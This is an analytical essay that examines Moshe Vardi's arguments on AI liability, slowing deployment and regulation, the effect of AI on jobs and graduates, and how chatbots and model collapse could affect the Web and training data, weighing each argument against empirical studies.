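
An opinion piece in Communications of the ACM urges people who disapprove of a big technology company not to buy from it, a view Vardi rejects. A boycott can work when the buyer suffers the harm and has an alternative. Someone who dislikes one chatbot's manner can switch to another in a minute. But when a model rejects a job application, the applicant did not choose the model, and the employer who did may be satisfied with it.

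Vardi doesn't name an AI company that has used the recycling tactic. Altman did close to the opposite in 2023, when he asked the US Senate to create a licensing agency. The nearest equivalent to the recycling tactic is probably the terms of service that users accept without reading. Vardi told Shapira that AI companies have no liability "because we have all signed click-through contracts".

This overstates what a contract can do. A contract binds the person who accepted it, but not a stranger whom the product harms, and courts sometimes refuse to enforce such terms even against users. *AI Accountability from the Outside In* (2026), a law paper, describes courts and scholars already working out how the rules on negligence, agency and defective products apply to AI. So liability exists but is unsettled, which is still bad for an injured person facing a rich company.

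### What slowing down would mean

Vardi's main demand is to "slow down" and publicly discuss a technology's benefits and risks before a company releases the finished product to everyone. His model, in *Considering the Impact of Technology on Society*, is the Amish council of elders. He says the elders accept mobile phones because talking to each other is good for a close community, but reject cars because they take people away from it.

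He also wants a regulatory agency that includes lawyers and philosophers as well as AI experts, because technologists don't understand enough about society and most people who study society don't understand the technology. He is wary of going much further because, he says, communism was an attempt to steer society collectively and it was a disaster.

Vardi answers the industry's complaint that regulation stifles innovation by saying that innovation is a means to human welfare, and that risky innovation may need slowing. The best argument against him comes from his own interview, where he credits mRNA vaccines with saving many lives because they came so quickly, and says that a five-year wait would have been disastrous. Delay can also harm people, and slowing the AI industry might delay new medicines.

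The vaccine is a better model for regulation than Vardi suggests. Its developers saved time by running stages in parallel and manufacturing doses before they had final results, but they still tested it on tens of thousands of volunteers before regulators authorised it. For most of his purposes, Vardi needs a test before release, and how long it takes is secondary.

Vardi prefers to compare AI with nuclear technology, where he says people recognised the dangers and regulated immediately. That is only partly right. The United States put atomic energy under a civilian commission in 1946, a year after it dropped two atomic bombs on Japan, and the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons dates from 1968.

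Technologists may be bad at thinking ahead. Vardi doubts that scientists and engineers are the best people to foresee long-term consequences and says he would pick the writers of the television series *Black Mirror*. Philosophy News, drawing on the business ethicist Daryl Koehn, sets out a more workable standard, under which businesses are responsible for harms that a reasonable person could anticipate. When a harm was truly unforeseeable, their duty is to fix the problem quickly and compensate people fairly. By this standard, a company that releases a language model today is responsible for the harm if the model invents facts or leaks private data, because both problems are foreseeable.

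Politicians have been moving away from Vardi's position. Drexel University's *Q+A* (2025) explains that some US states prefer to let the technology develop, while others think existing law may be adequate. In the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *When Did Common Sense AI Policy Become Radical?* (2026), a member of the Canadian government's AI task force says only four of its thirty members focus on safety.

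### One profession, many societies

In *Is Computing a Discipline in Crisis?*, a July 2024 column in Communications of the ACM, Vardi argued that the computing profession could act if governments hesitate. He started from a survey of thousands of AI researchers. They disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better, so the survey doesn't clearly support his call to slow down, but they broadly agreed that research on reducing risks deserved higher priority.

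Vardi searched for the word "risk" in the 2024 call for papers of NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences. He found it once, in a warning that papers breaking the rules "risk being removed without consideration". This search is a poor measure of the conference's concern about harm, because the same call listed safety, fairness and privacy among its topics, and Vardi acknowledges that papers had to follow a code of ethics.

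Vardi's stronger point is that nobody can speak for the field. The ACM, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the organisers of the international joint conference and the NeurIPS Foundation are separate bodies, and attempts to bring two of them together have failed. He would like one of them to convene a conversation about the future of AI. A precedent is Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, which was founded in the early 1980s to argue that nobody could write reliable enough software for President Reagan's missile-defence plan, and which dissolved in 2013.

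A conversation is a modest remedy for the problem Vardi describes. The ACM can't stop a company from releasing a model, and programmers don't need its permission to work. The ACM also depends somewhat on the industry. Vardi points out that Google pays for the $1 million prize that comes with the ACM's Turing Award.

His budget figures show how far Google's spending on AI exceeds public funding for computer science research. The computing directorate of the National Science Foundation, which funds about 80% of academic computer science research in the United States, had about $1.5 billion in 2024. That April, a Google executive said the company would spend more than $100 billion on AI. The ratio of nearly 70 to 1 overstates the gap, because Google's figure covers several years and includes chips and data centres. But even spread over ten years, it comes to more than $10 billion a year, over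 six times the directorate's 2024 budget.

Vardi thinks this matters because universities, unlike companies, exist to serve the common good. Corporate research can still benefit everyone, as it did when Google's researchers published the transformer. But Gebru's case shows that a company can also decide what its researchers may publish.

### New York's RAISE Act

Some of what Vardi asked for exists in American law. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

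The act holds the company responsible, so no one has to identify the engineer at fault. It is also partly forward-looking, since a developer must describe its precautions before anything goes wrong. But New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue, which may do little to deter a company that cares only about profit. The act is mainly concerned with catastrophes, so it would do little for someone who is misinformed by a chatbot or unfairly turned down for a job by a model. It also doesn't require the public discussion before release that Vardi wants.

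## Effects on work and on information

Vardi's concern about jobs began with what economists call labor polarization, in which high-skill and low-skill jobs grow while the jobs in between shrink. In *Considering the Impact of Technology on Society*, he calls people in computing the winners of this change and the American working class the losers. He also says that the minimum wage has not changed in 50 years. Congress has in fact raised it many times, but prices have risen faster, so his point about low pay still holds.

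### From the middle of the labor market to the top

Vardi takes his account from the MIT economist David Autor, whose 2014 paper he discussed in a column in Communications of the ACM. Autor starts from "Polanyi's paradox", the idea that people know how to do far more than they can explain. Programmers have to spell out rules, so computers took over tasks with clear rules, such as bookkeeping and repetitive factory work, and most of those jobs paid middling wages. Nobody can write down a procedure for cleaning a hotel room, which pays badly, or for arguing a legal case. In professional work like law, computers made people more productive and better paid. Autor's data showed middle-wage work shrinking in the United States and in 16 EU countries.

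Autor expected the economy to adjust eventually, while Vardi thought disruption more likely. Autor had noted that computer scientists were trying to get around the paradox with machines that learn from examples. Vardi thought such machines were unlikely to displace many workers within ten years, but that it would be risky to bet against them over fifty. LLMs, which learn from examples, have since strengthened his argument. In 2023 he told Houston Press that technology had usually been good for professionals but that now "automation is getting to professionals".

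The worry that models will do the work of lawyers and programmers is different from the worry about polarization, though Vardi doesn't really separate the two. If models do that work, jobs at the top shrink too, and the gap between the top and the middle could even narrow. Autor now hopes for something like this narrowing, and argued in a 2024 essay that AI could let people with moderate training do work that only doctors, lawyers and other experts do today. A study of about 5,000 customer-support agents by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond gives his argument some support. It found that an AI assistant raised the number of problems agents solved per hour by about 15%, with the largest gains among the least experienced.

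### Augmenting some workers and replacing others

In *Homo Ratiocinator (Reckoning Human)*, from early 2025, Vardi proposed a new name for our species because the state of the world made it hard for him to accept "sapiens", or "wise". The new name describes a human who reasons and computes. He ended by asking for machines "to augment, not replace, human intelligence".

The trouble with this goal is that the same machine can augment some workers and replace others. Vardi's example in Houston Press is an assistant who schedules appointments for a professor. If ChatGPT takes over the routine part, he says, a business may decide that one assistant can cover several people. ChatGPT would then have augmented that assistant and replaced the others. In the same article, Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, expects such tools to transform jobs more often than they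 replace them. The outcome depends on whether the employer uses the time saved to get more done or to employ fewer people.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Brynjolfsson and his Stanford colleagues Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, suggests that the distinction still matters. In payroll records covering millions of American workers, employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development, fell by 13% after late 2022 relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The falls were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, and did not appear where they mostly use it as an aid.

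Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard got a very different result in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). They surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Chatbots had spread widely, but the average effect on earnings and hours was close to zero, and the data ruled out average effects larger than about 1%. Users reported saving roughly 3% of their time.

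This disagreement is partly only apparent, because an average over all ages can hide a fall among beginners, and Danish employers may behave differently from American ones. The cause of the American fall is harder to settle. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues compared workers within the same company, which removes the effect of any shock that hits the whole company equally, but not of one that leads it to drop its junior programmers first. Their study is a good reason to take Vardi's worry seriously for people starting out, but a much weaker one for professionals in general. Neither study covers 2026, so neither measures the effect of the latest coding agents.

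### Computing graduates, drivers and mathematicians

Vardi used to be confident about his students' careers. As editor-in-chief, he warned in *Communications of the ACM* that a technology bust would probably reduce enrolments, but he thought a computing degree gave graduates solid prospects in almost every sector. "Between booms and busts, up we go!" he wrote. In November 2025, in *Computing Is Indeed a Discipline in Crisis*, he listed worsening job prospects for computing graduates and falling international enrolment among the signs of crisis.

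Other graduates are struggling too. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), citing Federal Reserve Bank of New York data, reports that recent graduates have had consistently higher unemployment than the workforce as a whole for the first time in decades. Young people with only a high-school diploma still do worse. An article from Ohio State University (2026) puts new graduates' unemployment at 5.7% in December 2025. Entry-level and internship postings on the job site Handshake fell by 15% that year, while applications per posting rose by 26%. The article adds that it is unclear how much of this is due to AI.

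Recent computing graduates were already struggling to find work before AI could have been a major cause. According to the New York Fed's figures for 2023, unemployment was 6.1% among recent computer science graduates, compared with about 3% among those in art history. Chatbots could write short programs that year, but few companies could have replaced programmers with them. AI may well have prolonged a slump that began for other reasons.

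By July 2026, PhD students were wondering whether they had been right to choose computer science. Vardi opened his column "Whither Computing?" with their doubts, according to the blog post *Wither/Whither the ACM* (2026). That October he told Avi Blizovsky that he had wrongly expected drivers to be among the first to lose their jobs and mathematicians among the last. Self-driving cars have spread more slowly than he expected, and young researchers in mathematical fields are asking what place they will have.

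Some of Vardi's earlier forecasts were right. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (Tucker Davey, 2017), an interview with him, already listed legal writing and financial services beside transportation among the non-routine work that AI was learning to do. But his forecasts probably didn't account for the consequences of mistakes. A model can learn from a thousand failed proofs without putting anyone at risk, but a car can't practise that way on a public road. How hard a task is for people turned out to be a poor guide to how hard it is for machines, and Vardi now advises students to be flexible and nimble.

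Vardi told Blizovsky that AI's effect will be much greater than the internet's, but that he fears an investment bubble whose collapse could do serious economic damage. He sees no contradiction, citing Amara's law, which holds that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. The internet, for example, went on to change commerce after the dot-com bubble burst. The two claims are compatible, but they are hard to test because Vardi gives no date for either. He also stresses that he is no business expert and relies partly on the financial press. The order of events matters to new graduates because a crash could eliminate junior jobs for several years, even if AI later creates plenty of work.

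### Writing as thinking

Vardi doesn't use ChatGPT for his own writing because, as he says in Vardi and Steffen's interview, "for me, writing is thinking". He compares it to a wheelchair offered to you everywhere you go. It would be convenient, but if you used it all the time you would eventually lose the ability to walk. Drafting an argument makes a writer find out whether it holds together, and someone who asks for a draft instead can miss that practice.

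A field experiment in Turkey came close to testing this, though with mathematics instead of writing. For *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave some of nearly a thousand high-school students access to GPT-4 during practice sessions. Students with an ordinary chat interface solved 48% more practice problems correctly than students without AI, but scored 17% worse than them on an exam where no one could use it. Another group used a version that gave hints instead of answers, with the hints prepared with teachers, and did not score significantly worse on the exam.

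Vardi's worry is well founded for people who are still learning, but the damage depends on how the tool works. The experiment is weaker evidence about professors with decades of practice. The wheelchair comparison also leaves out people who need the help, such as a researcher who thinks clearly but has to publish in a third language.

Vardi doubts that many people will share his restraint. In his August 2025 column, *Will AI Destroy the World Wide Web?*, he quotes the biblical line about eating bread "in the sweat of thy face" and observes that humans don't like hard work. Because writing is hard mental work, he expects people to hand it to machines, including much of what they publish on the Web.

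### How chatbots could starve the Web

The column's argument is a chain in which each step is supposed to cause the next.

1. A chatbot, or the AI Overview at the top of a Google results page, answers a question directly. Vardi's example is how to balance the wheels of a car.
2. People therefore visit fewer Web pages.
3. Advertisers lose their reason to pay for Google's ads, which have financed free search.
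4. People lose their reason to publish pages.
5. LLMs lose one of their main sources of training data.

Good evidence supports the early steps. *Connecting the dots* (Brookings, 2024) had to rely largely on forecasts, such as the research firm Gartner's prediction that search engines would send 25% less traffic to the Web by 2026. The Pew Research Center later measured clicks directly, tracking the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of searches with an AI summary and 15% of searches without one. They clicked on a source inside the summary only 1% of the time. Vardi teaches his students always to click through to the source, and he was clearly right to doubt that many people do.

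Pew's comparison may exaggerate the effect, since Google shows summaries more often for questions that a short answer can settle. But in January 2026 the Reuters Institute reported that visits from Google search to more than 2,500 news sites had fallen by about a third in a year.

The third step is weaker, because Vardi treats the Web's business model as one thing when Google can prosper even if publishers fail. Google sells much of its advertising on its own results page, where people see it whether or not they go on to another site, and it can also put ads beside an AI answer. In the third quarter of 2025, just after the column appeared, its search revenue was about 15% higher than a year earlier. Publishers lose because their websites earn money from advertising only when somebody visits.

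People can also stop publishing for reasons unrelated to advertising. Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs studied Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions for free. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, activity fell by about 25% compared with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had less access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful at the time. The volunteers had no advertising income to lose. People asked ChatGPT instead, so there were fewer public questions to answer. This supports the fourth step better than Vardi's own reasoning does.

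Some publishers now also get paid by licensing their text to AI companies. News Corp's deal with OpenAI was reportedly worth $250 million over five years, according to Brookings. Such deals could keep large newsrooms writing, but a mechanic with a web page about wheel balancing is unlikely to be offered one. If people published less, the effect on AI companies would be gradual, because they would keep the text they have already collected and lack only new text about new things.

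### Model collapse

In Vardi's second route to the same outcome, people keep publishing but let a model do the writing, so later models train on text from earlier ones. He cites *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024). The paper defines model collapse as a degenerative process in which each generation's output pollutes the next one's training data. Models first lose the "tails", meaning rare words, facts and styles, and later their output loses most of its variety.

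A small example shows why. Suppose a phrase makes up 1 in every 1,000 phrases of human text, and a model trains on a random sample of 1,000 phrases. The chance that the phrase is missing from the sample is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, or 37%.

Suppose also that the model reproduces the frequencies in its sample exactly, and that each later model learns only from the previous one's output. If the phrase was missing from the sample, the model never produces it and it can't return. If it appeared twice, the next model starts from 2 in 1,000. The phrase's frequency therefore drifts at random, and the chance that it has disappeared is about 53% after two generations, 73% after five and 84% after ten. A phrase ten times as common has only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of vanishing in the first generation, so rare phrases tend to disappear first. Shumailov and colleagues prove that in this simple setting only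 one item eventually survives.

Unlike a model that only counts phrases, a real network gives some probability to phrases it has never seen. Real networks also make errors of their own, which can slow the process or speed it up. The researchers repeatedly fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, first on Wikipedia text and then on the output of the previous generation. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers led to a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original text in every round, performance got only slightly worse.

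That last result already conflicts with Vardi's summary that an LLM-generated Web would be "useless" for training. He does give the counterargument that collapse need not happen if machine text adds to human text instead of replacing it. In the research behind this counterargument, *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained series of small language models on children's stories. The error rose with every generation when each model's output replaced the previous data, but stayed level or fell when they added the output to everything collected so far. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so text written entirely by machines was good enough to teach a small model coherent English.

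They explain the difference with a simple linear model. Say that fitting it once adds one unit of error. If data are replaced, each generation adds another full unit, so after n generations the error is n. If data accumulate, the newest batch is only 1/n of the total. Its error shrinks by the same factor, and because the measure is squared error, it contributes 1/n². The total is then at most

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64,

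however many generations follow. More data alone would not achieve this. If each generation trains on a larger but wholly synthetic set, the sum becomes 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows slowly but without limit.

A bounded error can still include the losses Vardi cares about. In the same paper, image models trained on accumulated pictures of faces still produced both men and women but no longer seemed to produce glasses and other accessories. This is a loss of tails, though the researchers count the overall result as avoiding or greatly slowing collapse.

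Later papers often disagree because they use the word "collapse" differently. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) finds that collapse generally persists in mixed data unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. It makes the comparison with a model trained only on real data, and uses "collapse" to mean that adding more of the mixture eventually stops helping. *Position* (2025) replies that under accumulation the real share itself falls towards zero and the error still doesn't grow without limit. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is unavoidable under pure replacement, but finds that keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome. These results are compatible, because a little human text can stop a model from getting worse forever even though machine text can still leave it worse than human text alone would have.

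Vardi says only time will tell whether machine text is being added to the human text on the Web or replacing it. For AI companies, it is much closer to being added. Brookings cites Pew's finding that a quarter of the pages created between 2013 and 2023 no longer exist, but a company that copied those pages still has them. Companies can also filter the text they add. For example, a proof accepted by the Lean proof checker is sound training material whether a person or a model wrote it, because the check adds information from outside the model.

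New subjects are more exposed because there is no older human text about them to fall back on. If a law passes in 2027 and nearly every page about it comes from a model paraphrasing other models, an early mistake could spread through the later pages. The proof that accumulation works does not cover this case, since it assumes that the first batch of data was real.
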